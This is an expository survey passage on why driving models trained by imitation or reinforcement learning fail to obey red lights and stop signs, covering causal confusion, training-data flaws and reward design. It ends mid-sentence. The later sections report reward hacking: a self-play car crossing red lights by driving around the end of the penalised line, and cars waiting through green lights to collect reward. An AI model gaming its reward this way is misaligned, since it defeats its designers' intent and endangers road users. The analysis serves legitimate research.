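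When an imitating model relies on such a signal instead of the expert's actual reason, the problem is usually called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model whose camera films both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model can reproduce the recorded braking almost perfectly by braking whenever the lamp is on. It fails on the road because there is no longer a driver whose braking turns on the lamp. An identical model drives better with the dashboard masked out, even though it has less information.

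### Stuck at a green light

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and a computer records it twice a second. In 59 of the 60 frames, the driver holds the brake, as in the frame before. In the remaining frame, the light has turned green and the driver pulls away. A model that always repeats the previous action is right in 98% of the frames without using the light, so using the light would improve its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

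When tested on recordings, the copying model misses the moment the driver pulls away but is right again in the next frame, because the "previous action" in its input comes from the recorded driver, who has started moving by then. When the model drives the car, the previous action in its input is its own. It held the brake in frame 60, so it holds the brake in frame 61 and every frame after that, and the car never pulls away.

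Codevilla and colleagues called this failure the inertia problem. Their model received a camera image and the car's speed, and low speed was the misleading cue because a stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as they added training data. In an empty town and weather that were both new to the model, it ran out of time in 4% of episodes after training on 10 hours of driving and in 42% after training on 100 hours. The share of lights it crossed on red also rose, from 64% to 78%.

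As a remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. They expected this to make the image features capture cues related to speed, such as free road or the state of a light, and to make the planner depend less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% with no traffic but only from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

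### Driving through on red

Repeating the previous action can also make a model run a red light. Over a 10-second approach to a red light, sampled twice a second, the driver switches from cruising to braking in one frame out of 20. A model that repeats its last action keeps cruising through that frame, so the next frame's "previous action" is also cruising. If a car ahead is braking, the shrinking gap is a strong enough cue to make the model stop, which looks like a response to the light, but when the model's car is first in line, it lacks that cue and drives through.

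In most frames of driving data, a model can closely match the expert by copying the expert's previous action. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), Chuang, Yang and colleagues measured how much the expert's steering and acceleration changed between frames in the 100-hour dataset that Codevilla and colleagues had collected. The change was almost zero in 69% of frames.

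They also directly tested how much a model depended on past images. Their basic model received the current camera image and six earlier ones, but no speed reading. They took frames in which the car was moving and the model planned to drive on, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The model switched to stopping in 41% of these scenes, though nothing in them required a stop.

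### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trained models to imitate experts at simple control tasks and Atari games, and gave one version of each model an extra input, the expert's previous action. In the games, this was a small digit in a corner of the screen. The models with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the models without it, or never did. In Pong, the model with the digit predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the model without it, but played worse.

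They found the same pattern in another team's driving experiment, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. But when driving, it needed more than twice as many interventions (an average of 2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

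Tests on recorded driving can therefore reward the shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that planners given only the car's own state and a navigation command, with no image of the scene, have scored competitively on such tests. In response, NavSim's designers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed. Huang and colleagues list a 0% success rate for AD-MLP, a planner of this kind, when it has to drive on Bench2Drive.

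De Haan and colleagues proposed using experiments to find the true causes when a model follows the wrong cues. If a planner's inputs are the colour of the light, whether the car ahead is braking, and the planner's own last action, there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of causes. The researchers train one network to drive with any combination by hiding a random selection of inputs in each example. Then they either let the network drive with different combinations and keep the one that earns the highest reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the combinations lead to different actions. In Pong, the method correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit.

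Letting the network act took only tens of attempts on the simple control tasks, but in some of those attempts the network relied on the wrong inputs. A car would have to run red lights to show that its last action is a bad guide, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The method also needs inputs that separate cleanly into causes and non-causes. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each number mixed several quantities, the results got worse. They did not test the method on driving.

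### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs only recordings. They split the model into two networks. A memory network learns to predict from past images how the action changes, r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}, where a_t is the expert's current action and a_{t−1} the previous one. A policy network predicts the action itself from only the current image and the memory network's features. Training the policy network cannot alter those features, so it cannot push the memory network back towards copying.

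In the 30-second wait, the change is zero in 59 frames out of 60. An answer of "no change" is still right 98% of the time, but the memory network needs nothing from the past images to produce it. Only features that signal a change can improve its predictions further. The formal version of the argument is an inequality:

I(m; a_t | a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m)

The left side is the information that the memory features m add about the current action when the previous action is known. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the change in action given the previous action, which depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about the change given m. Predicting the change better shrinks the second term and so raises the lower bound on the left side.

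The table compares the method with others on the NoCrash benchmark, in dense traffic in the training town. Figures are episodes out of 100, averaged over three trained copies.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13 | 76 | 11 |
| Plain imitation with past images | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| Past images hidden at random in training | 36 | 45 | 20 |
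| Adversarial training to erase the previous action | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| Extra weight on frames where the action changes | 42 | 34 | 25 |
| Expert corrects the model's own drives (DAgger) | 43 | 35 | 23 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52 | 25 | 23 |

When the past was hidden completely (first row), the car rarely got stuck, but without past images or a speed reading it could not tell how fast anything was moving, and it crashed in three-quarters of the episodes. Hiding past images at random left the success rate about the same, with fewer timeouts but more collisions. DAgger, which is usually a strong remedy, needed 150,000 extra labels from the expert and still came second.

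Chuang and colleagues also counted the share of junctions that each model crossed on green. The share was 30.6% for plain imitation with past images, 42.1% with extra weight on frames where the action changes, and 66.3% with prediction of the change. This is a large improvement, but the best model still crossed about a third of the junctions when the light was not green.

The explanation for why the method works is less certain than the result. A version whose memory network learned to predict the previous action, information that should be removed according to the theory, still reached the goal in 47 episodes. Its range of results across training runs overlapped with the full method's. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping past images away from the policy network. The method also adds computation while driving, because the car must run a second image network.

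### Stalls that are really misread colours

When a car stays stopped at a green light, the network may instead have misclassified the light as red. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate this error from the habit of copying earlier actions. Its model receives the car's speed and its previous steering, throttle and brake, so it could still learn to copy them. The first stage learns to predict whether the car should stop for a light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and the second stage uses that prediction to control the car.

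The first stage reduced inertia. In a familiar town in new weather, it cut the share of episodes that failed because of stalls from 40% to 8% with no traffic, and from 20% to 2% with moderate traffic. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that stalls are most common in the empty town because the light is the only cue there, whereas in traffic the model can also start moving when the car ahead does. If so, some models that seem to respond to green lights are following other cars.

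The first stage also reduced red-light running, from 38% of lights to 14% in training conditions and from 75% to 52% in a new town and new weather. However, it needs a label on every training frame for why the expert was stopping. A simulator can supply this label, but a recording of a human driver does not include it.

The team then examined 50 episodes in which the full model still got stuck at a light. For cars standing at a green light, they found the part of the image that the model attended to most and searched the training data for the parts the network represented most similarly. These matches included a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. The network had apparently detected a reason to stop that was not there, and better image processing would help more than any change to the car's memory.

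This is suggestive, but a similar representation does not prove that the model stopped for that reason. These 50 episodes were also the ones left after the first stage had removed most of the inertia, so misread colours probably explain a smaller share of an ordinary model's stalls.

### Moving objects to see what the plan depends on

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in the planner of the same name by editing the scene and watching how the plan changed. Smirnova and colleagues later retrained this planner to obey signs. It learned by copying a rule-based CARLA program, and its input is easy to edit because it is mostly a list of objects. It also does well on standard benchmarks, with a driving score of 92 on Bench2Drive and a slightly higher score on Longest6 v2 than the program it copied.

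The edits exposed several fixed habits:

- **Roadworks.** When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane or to the roadside, the planner still swerved as if the site blocked its own lane. When they left the warning sign in place and removed the cones behind it, the planner drove at the sign.
- **The car's own angle.** With oncoming traffic blocking the way around an obstacle, the planner correctly waited. When the researchers rotated the waiting car by 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving. The program it copied only turns out when the road is clear, so "already turning" had come to mean "clear to go".
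- **Speed limits.** When a pedestrian crossed ahead, a higher speed limit moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. The planner apparently used the limit to estimate how fast the car was going and therefore how long it would take to brake.

The rotation result suggests a similar problem at junctions. If an expert starts a left turn only when there is a gap, a model trained on it would learn that a car already at an angle may go, regardless of oncoming traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not test this, and none of their edits changed a traffic light or a stop sign.

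Such an edit would reveal little about recognizing traffic lights, because the planner never has to recognize one. Its input contains a box at the stop line only while a red or yellow light applies to the car or, at a stop sign, until the car has stopped. It remains untested whether the planner responds to the box or to the cars that usually queue behind it.

### Hiding the misleading input

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the car's own speed because, in early experiments, the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of including it. One result is the planner's reliance on speed limits. Another is a failure in a scene where a parked car pulls out. When the other car was closer than 6 metres, the planner called for driving at 36 km/h straight into it, although the planner's own car might already have been standing still. Without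 its speed as an input, the planner cannot tell whether its car is moving or stopped.

Hiding one cue can also make a model rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a system for flying drones, the model copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, it relied on the measured velocity instead.

Some driving researchers hide inputs only during training. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes how training for two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, drops the leading car from examples or masks the self-driving car's own state. Dropping the leading car directly addresses the problem of models following other cars at lights, because only the light is left to explain why the recorded driver stopped. But if the driver stopped because the leading car had broken down at a green light, the edited example teaches the model to stop for no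 reason.

All these methods require retraining the planner. *MOON* (2026) avoids this for robots that follow written directions. It leaves the network unchanged and erases the robot's memory of past images only when an alarm signals that the robot has gone off course. For a car, the alarm would have to sound before the car reaches the stop line.

### Correcting the examples

Training labels can also conflict with the light shown in the frame. A label is usually the path the expert drove in the few seconds after the frame was recorded. If the light turns green one second after the frame and the expert sets off at once, the frame shows a red light and a stopped car, but the label shows the car driving away. With labels that cover two seconds, this can happen in the last few frames of every wait, and the model learns that a red light sometimes means go.

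Chang, Kim and colleagues call this future leakage in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their program finds each moment when the light facing the car turns green, or when a standing car switches from braking to accelerating. It then relabels a fixed interval before that moment so that the car stays in place with the brake fully on. They trained a camera-based model with and without the new labels on about 2.6 million frames from MORAI, a simulator of Korean roads. The model trained on the original labels sometimes began to accelerate while the light was still red.

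Across ten test scenarios, each driven three times, the average driving score rose from 73.0 to 87.2. This is a gain of 14 points, or 19% of the original score, though Chang and colleagues describe it as about 14%. The gain averaged 12 points in the three scenarios that test compliance with traffic lights and 15 points in the other seven, with the largest gains at a roundabout and an unprotected left turn. Chang and colleagues did not report red-light violations separately.

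The new labels may cause a problem that these scores do not measure. They remove the frames in which a stopped car was labeled to start moving, and a model prone to inertia already sees few of those. Both detection rules look only for departures, so they miss the opposite leak, in which a label can show the car braking for a light that is green in the image but about to turn yellow.

Huang and colleagues also trace the problem to the labels, but for a different reason. A recorded path includes the driver's habits and small errors, which nothing in the scene explains. They therefore moved the target path onto the lane centre wherever the two were close, trained the model to choose a lane, and penalised paths that would overlap other vehicles' predicted positions. The resulting model scored 78 on Bench2Drive, compared with 42 for VAD, whose design it largely shares.

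None of these three signals depends on a traffic light, since the centre of the lane is the same on red and green. The model learned to detect lights in an earlier stage of training, but it did worse than DriveTransformer on the "Traffic Sign" group. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each signal only on merging and overtaking, so their results support the method for lane choice and collisions but not for obeying lights.

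Fixes for causal confusion have so far been specific to the cue involved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that, apart from having an expert correct the model as it drives, no fix for one form of the problem has been shown to work on another. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that driving models that describe the scene in words have achieved better closed-loop results, but that it is unclear whether they reason about causes or have learned a new shortcut in the language.

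## What the demonstrations fail to show

A model can learn a rule by imitation only if the driving it copies follows that rule for reasons the model can detect. This condition fails in simulation when the expert reacts to things the model's cameras do not show, and on real roads when the human expert ignores the rule.

### An expert that knows too much

Most models that drive in CARLA copy a program that takes its information directly from the simulator, because collecting human driving there is expensive. The copying model, called the student, gets only sensor data. Researchers call this arrangement "learning by cheating".

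Suppose the student's camera image is 960 pixels wide and 480 high and covers 60 degrees horizontally. It then covers about 32 degrees vertically, so a lamp hanging 4 metres above the camera leaves the picture once the car is within about 14 metres of it. If the lamp hangs just beyond the stop line, it is out of view for the whole wait. The expert still has access to the light's state, but the student's recording shows a car standing at a junction and later pulling away with no visible cause. The student can fit these frames only by using something else that accompanies waiting, such as its own low speed.

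Nguyen and colleagues rewrote PDM-Lite, an existing rule-based expert, to remove such mismatches, and called the new version LEAD. Its stopping rule considers only lights inside the student's camera view. LEAD also ignores cars and pedestrians that the cameras could not show, allowing for weather and time of day. The student is not given speed limits and sees the signs only occasionally, so LEAD keeps to the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby cars, whichever is lower. When no other cars are nearby, the student still has nothing to infer the limit from.

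The remaining changes make the expert more cautious, because PDM-Lite relied on exact speeds that a student cannot measure. A gap in oncoming traffic that is long enough at 50 km/h may be too short at 60 km/h, but the two scenes look nearly identical on camera. A student trained on the expert's turn in the first scene may also turn in the second. During such turns, LEAD treats oncoming cars as larger than they are, which leaves more room. It also brakes for visible hazards nearby even when their predicted paths do not cross its own, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain.

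To test the new expert, the team trained the same model, an earlier version of TransFuser, on equally large datasets from the two experts:

| Training data from | Longest6 v2 driving score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |

Both gains are more than twice the larger standard deviation across the three trained copies. The two experts score almost the same (97.0 and 96.8 on Bench2Drive, 73 each on Longest6 v2), so the student improved because one expert's driving was easier to copy, not because that expert drove better.

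These scores measure all the changes together, so they do not show how much the rule about visible lights contributed. The more cautious braking may have contributed more, since TransFuser models lose most of their points on long routes to collisions. The changes also closed only about a tenth of the student's gap to the expert on Bench2Drive and less than a quarter on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues later raised the scores further, to 42.1 and 89.3, by changing how the model receives its route.

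### How often people stop

Human drivers have no access to a simulator's data, so recordings of them avoid most of this mismatch, but people often break the rules, most of all at stop signs. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a page on an Arizona cycling-law website, collects studies of drivers who had no other traffic to wait for. Feest found in 1968 that 15% of them stopped fully. McKelvie found 24.1% in 1986, counting only stops of at least two seconds, and Lebbon found 4.6% in 2007. At four residential junctions that Trinkaus watched over 17 years, the share fell from about 37% to 1%.

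A recent camera study in Colorado found better compliance, partly because it included drivers who had to stop for traffic. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* reports that 44.5% of vehicles did not stop properly at stop signs. The cycling group ran the study with Obvio, a company that makes enforcement cameras. According to Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, they filmed about 49,000 vehicles in total, spending half an hour at each of 196 sites. They picked sites where residents had raised safety concerns, so the statewide rate of improper stops may be lower.

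Drivers stop at stop signs mostly when other traffic is present. Researchers at Iowa State University estimated that a full or rolling stop was 7.6 times more likely at an all-way stop when there was a driver on another approach, and about 55 times more likely at a T-junction when there was a vehicle on the main road. Many people in effect treat a stop sign as a yield sign, so the demonstrations a model copies contain plenty of giving way but few full stops at empty junctions.

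In Feest's figures, 15% of drivers stopped, 58% rolled through at 2 to 10 mph and 22% at 10 to 20 mph. The average speed of these three groups, using the midpoint of each range, is about 7 mph (11 km/h), and the median is about the same. A model trained on these drivers with either squared or absolute error would therefore tend to pass the sign at roughly 7 mph, and by the standard of its training this would be good imitation.

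People run red lights much less often. The rate in the Colorado study was 1.7%, and the lowest rate in a video study of Iowa junctions, described by the Federal Highway Administration, was 0.45 violations per 1,000 entering vehicles. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses drone recordings of six Chinese junctions, reports a far higher maximum of 18.06% of motor vehicles at one junction. A program labelled these violations, and the team had not yet checked the labels systematically by hand. Traffic at that junction moves much like traffic at a roundabout, which probably makes it harder to match cars to lights.

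Errors in the recorded light states can also make drivers look worse than they are. Researchers train prediction and planning models on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. According to its original labels, at least one vehicle crosses on red in 15.7% of the nine-second clips at junctions with lights. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) attributes most of these crossings to bad data. Its program inferred the lights' colours from how the cars moved and from which lights can be green together, and filled in the 71.7% of light states that were missing. With the new labels, the share of clips with a violation fell to 2.9%.

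The share of drivers who run a light is lower still, since a clip usually contains many vehicles. But the program treats a car crossing the line at speed as evidence of a green light, so it may have relabeled some real violations as legal crossings. Under the original labels, cars appear to drive through red in nearly one clip in six, so a planner trained on those labels may learn to give the light less weight.

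A model could easily learn to roll through stop signs by imitating human drivers, but human habits are unlikely to explain a high rate of red-light running. They cannot explain violations by CARLA models that learned from programs that obey traffic rules.

### What Tesla programmed and what it trained

The best-known case of a car rolling through stop signs is no evidence about learning, because Tesla programmed the behaviour. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes a function called "rolling stop" in Full Self-Driving (Beta), the company's driver-assistance software. Tesla introduced it in an update in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) under seven conditions:

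- The owner had enabled the function in the settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was already travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. In January 2022, Tesla discussed the function twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The company then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes connected with the function.

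For version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, Tesla replaced hand-written driving code with a trained network. In a 2023 demonstration that InsideEVs reported, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software, said company data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Elon Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

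This was one junction on one drive, and Tesla did not explain how it arrived at the 0.5%. Still, imitating such drivers would produce this behaviour. If the figure is right, 10,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign would contain only about 50 full stops, so a developer would have to select those or deliberately collect more.

People who prepare the training data can also make a model less likely to follow a rule. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* recounts Business Insider's interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers who labelled video clips from customers' cars. In the original article, quoted by Quartz, seven workers said Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of traffic rules. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that they would not train the system to follow them. One former worker thought the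 aim was to "train it to drive like a human would". InsideEVs' article includes no reply from Tesla.

These are workers' accounts, and neither article establishes how many clips were involved or whether the cars then ignored the signs. If the accounts are accurate, a system trained this way would probably learn that it may turn right on red after stopping, but not that a sign can forbid it.

At least five former labellers told Reuters that they routinely saw clips of Teslas exceeding the speed limit with the software engaged, and that engineers and managers gave the problem low priority (The Next Web, 2026). NHTSA has also investigated complaints that cars using the software broke traffic rules at junctions.

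### Whether a car should drive as people do

Some researchers think automated cars should depart from the written rules where people do. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how well drivers in the Waymo dataset followed the rules on safe distance and speed limits, and found that they often deviated from both. It concludes that automated cars need to know how people actually drive in order to drive more flexibly, and suggests using the measured behaviour to shape rewards in reinforcement learning. But common behaviour is not necessarily safe, and the study did not examine signs or lights.

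Crash research offers better support. *Stop Sign Compliance* quotes a 2000 study by Stokes and colleagues of rural junctions where only the side road has to stop. Most crashes there appeared to involve drivers who pulled out and could not accelerate fast enough to avoid main-road traffic, often after misjudging its speed. Disregard for the sign was not the main cause. If so, stopping matters less than judging the gap, which a yield sign already requires.

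Some places have written this view into law for cyclists. Hammon (2024), in *Research*, an article on the planning site Planetizen, reports that an Oregon State University study found that laws letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs did not lead cyclists or motorists to act unsafely. That result does not carry over to cars, which are heavier and faster and whose drivers usually have a poorer view.

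The law lets drivers use judgment at a yield sign, when they are too close to an amber light to stop, and often when turning right on red, but a stop sign always requires a full stop. Where a full stop serves no purpose, the road authority can put up a yield sign instead, and some of the non-compliance in the studies probably reflects badly placed stop signs. At Trinkaus's four junctions, for example, the stop signs were meant to control speeding and discourage through traffic, a use that FHWA's manual advises against.

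Common practice among human drivers is a much weaker justification for breaking the rules at red lights. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's page *Red light running* reports that crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023. The institute also found that cameras reduced the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes in large cities by 21%, so stricter compliance saves lives.

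Even a developer who wants a car to roll through some stop signs has a reason not to teach this by imitation. Tesla specified its seven conditions for rolling through, so a regulator could read them and object. A model trained by imitation must infer such conditions from clips of drivers who rolled through for good and bad reasons, and the clips don't show which reasons were good unless someone crashes.

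### Mistakes that recordings rarely contain

Crashes and near misses are scarce in recorded driving. Li and colleagues describe ordinary traffic data as overwhelmingly safe and compliant, with very few critical events. Nguyen and colleagues used a Waymo test set made up of situations that account for less than 0.03% of daily driving. Most recorded violations end without harm, so a model's training data contain few examples of what a violation can lead to.

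Recordings also seldom show a driver refusing a navigation instruction, such as one to turn left where a sign forbids it. Many datasets derive the instruction from the route the driver went on to take, so it can never conflict with a sign the driver obeyed. PlanT-2 had a better chance of learning to follow the sign in such a conflict, because it trained on drives in which coded sign rules could override the planned route.

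The demonstrations also rarely show drivers recovering from mistakes. If a model brakes slightly late for a red light and stops three metres past the line, it should stay there until it can move safely. But nearly every recorded car in that position was crossing on green, so the closest examples show a car accelerating into the junction, and a model that follows them runs the red light.

The same problem affects steering. Nguyen and colleagues trained their student only on driving that stayed on the route, where steering and speed always suited each other. When an earlier version of the model left the route, it steered hard towards the next route point at a speed that did not suit the turn. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap between student and expert to such compounding errors. They suggest letting the model drive during training, with expert corrections or rewards.

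## Learning the rules from rewards instead of examples

Unlike a model that copies recordings, one that learns by trial and error will stop past the line many times in training and learn how each way of continuing is rewarded or penalised. It has no human driver to copy, so it cannot learn anyone's rolling stops. But someone has to turn each traffic rule into a reward or a penalty, and the model will learn whatever behaviour is rewarded, including behaviour that nobody intended.

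### Self-play step by step

In self-play, copies of one model drive all the cars, so the traffic improves along with the model. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a model in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The simulator puts up to 150 cars at random places on a map and gives each one a destination. Gigaflow runs 38,400 of these worlds at once.
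2. About three times a second, each car receives a list of nearby cars, lanes, stop lines and light colours, and the shared network decides how it should accelerate and steer. There are no camera images.
3. The simulator moves the cars and works out a separate reward for each. A car earns points for reaching goals and moving forward. It loses points for hitting something, leaving the road, braking harshly or crossing a stop line on red.
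4. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely. The loop then starts again with the updated network in every car.

The Gigaflow model drove 1.6 billion km this way in under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The size of the penalties varies from car to car during training. Each car has access to its own penalties but not those of the others, so the model learns both to stop at red lights and to mostly ignore them, and to handle other cars that do either. After training, engineers choose the penalties, and a low one for red lights makes the car more likely to run them.

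Red lights cause a particular difficulty because reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value for every tenth of a second of delay. If driving on now would bring rewards worth G, waiting t seconds cuts them to G × 0.99^(10t). Running the light therefore pays whenever

G × (1 − 0.99^(10t)) > P

where P is the penalty. With G = 1.5 and P = 1, a 10-second wait costs 0.95 and the car does best to stay put. A 60-second wait costs almost 1.5, so it does best to drive through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by never letting a red light last more than 10 seconds in training. They found that the model also waited at the much longer red lights in benchmarks.

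### No reward for yielding

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen are building a similar system, which they want to put into a real car in the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes their first models. The researchers trained these on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, placing 32 cars at a time in a 200-metre square. A car earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint. It lost up to 1 point for hitting another vehicle, or more at speed, and up to 1 point for crossing a stop line at a red light.

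The team set no penalty for crossing the line at a yield or stop sign, because they did not want cars to stop there on an empty road. The map stores both signs as the same kind of line, and the team treated every such line as a yield line because yield signs are much more common in Tartu. They also gave no reward for yielding, so cars could learn to yield only from the collision penalty.

The 63 staged conflicts mentioned earlier took place at junctions and roundabouts, and none ended in a collision. One car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a line in front of it, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. The main-road car gave way in 59% of the conflicts and the side-road car in only 41%. The 95% interval for the main-road share is roughly 46% to 70%, which includes 50%, so priority may have had no effect on which car gave way.

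Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one conflict. In that conflict, the side-road car failed to yield when it could see the line but yielded when it could not. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not to respect priority.

This is to be expected, because one of the two cars has to slow down but the collision penalty is the same whichever it is. Copies of one network can settle on any pattern, such as letting the faster car through, because both follow it. Drivers who do not share a network need a rule that both know, which is why the signs exist. A person on the main road expects the side-road car to wait and may not brake in time if it doesn't. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since models that maximise rewards may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

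In Gigaflow's best-known result, cars averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but in traffic made up of copies of the same model and with penalties set to put safety first. This shows how well the copies drive together, but it doesn't show that they would yield to whoever has the right of way.

In Tartu, the car did learn some rules without a specific reward for them. In 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes first in all but one. It was less reliable around pedestrians, stopping for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. If the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The difference may be because turning from the wrong lane tends to lead to a collision, whereas driving past someone standing on the kerb brings no penalty.

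### What the violations looked like

The Tartu team also ran their models on three CARLA tests and watched recordings of the violations. They looked at 117 stop-sign violations:

| What happened | Share of 117 |
|---|---|
| There was nobody the car needed to yield to | 62% |
| The car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and caused a dangerous situation | 14% |

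All of these break the rule at a stop sign, but most of the first group would be legal at a yield sign. The dangerous group, about 16 cases, is a share of violations and not of all approaches, so we can't tell from it how often the model pulls out dangerously. At least two of the model's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

They also inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. The training simulator penalised a car only if it was touching the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction, and the team think this mismatch caused the violations. Most of these cars probably would not have violated the Vienna Convention, which forbids passing the line on red.

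The other 16%, about 18 cases, are more worrying because they involve reward hacking. In the training simulator, the red line covers only the lane that leads into the junction, and the model had learned to move into the oncoming lane, go around the end of the line and cross on red without a penalty.

The size of the penalties helps explain the detour. In these tests, the car would have lost 1 point for crossing the red line. It lost about 0.025 points for each tenth of a second it drove against the direction of a lane, so a two-second detour lost it only about half a point. The team suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whatever route the car takes.

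### Why Gigaflow ran so few red lights

The Tartu team compared their results with those published for Gigaflow. They trained two networks, a Transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets.

| CARLA test | Red lights, Tartu Transformer | Red lights, Tartu Deep Sets | Red lights, Gigaflow | Stop signs, Tartu Transformer | Stop signs, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 2.20 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
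| LAV | 3.66 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 (older version) | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The figures in the comparison have no unit. CARLA papers usually report violations per kilometre, which would make 0.01 one red-light violation per 100 km. The ratio between the models is the same in any unit, as long as all the figures use the same one.

The stop-line mismatch cannot explain the whole gap. Even if 84% of the Transformer's violations on the Leaderboard routes disappeared, its rate would still be about 0.35, 35 times Gigaflow's.

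The rewards look similar, and the Tartu team believe they modelled lights much as Gigaflow did, so they find its low violation rate puzzling. The Gigaflow paper is inconsistent about stop signs. Its main text lists a penalty for running red lights or stop signs, but its appendix describes one only for crossing the line on red. I suspect the main text is right, because CARLA's checker fails any car that rolls past a stop sign, even on an empty road, and a model with no reason to stop there would fail often, as the Tartu models did. The Gigaflow team may instead have presented CARLA's stop signs to the model as something it already stopped for, such as a red light.

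Scale is the most obvious difference. Gigaflow's model has about ten times as many parameters, though the Tartu team found in early experiments that larger networks helped little. Gigaflow's model also trained on about 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 for the Transformer and 630 for Deep Sets. Deep Sets ran fewer lights than the Transformer on all three tests, but this is weak evidence that more experience helps, because Deep Sets also completed much less of its routes (36% against 67% on Longest6) and so met fewer lights.

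Gigaflow's model was also trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu models had never driven on a CARLA map. Training with stop lines where CARLA puts them may avoid the mismatch altogether. The Gigaflow team also trained many models and watched videos of their crashes to find errors in the simulator. They describe doing this only for collisions and cars leaving the road, but this kind of work would also expose a car driving around a red line.

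No experiment separates these explanations. The cheapest test would be to train the Tartu model on CARLA's maps and change nothing else.

### Ending the drive at a red light

A model can also learn from rewards without self-play. *DriveZero* compared a model trained as a single car with one that also controlled up to ten of the vehicles around it, and the second scored about the same even after twice as many training updates. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a single car in CARLA's traffic, giving it an overhead picture of the scene that includes the traffic lights.

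They first repeated the training of Roach, whose reward depends on how closely the car matches a speed computed by hand-written rules. That speed is zero at a red light, so a car standing there earns points continuously. CARLA's lights stay red for much longer than they stay green, and some copies of the model learned to wait through the green for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light. In one example the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up once past it.

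CaRL's reward leaves no such loophole, because the total a car can earn is limited:

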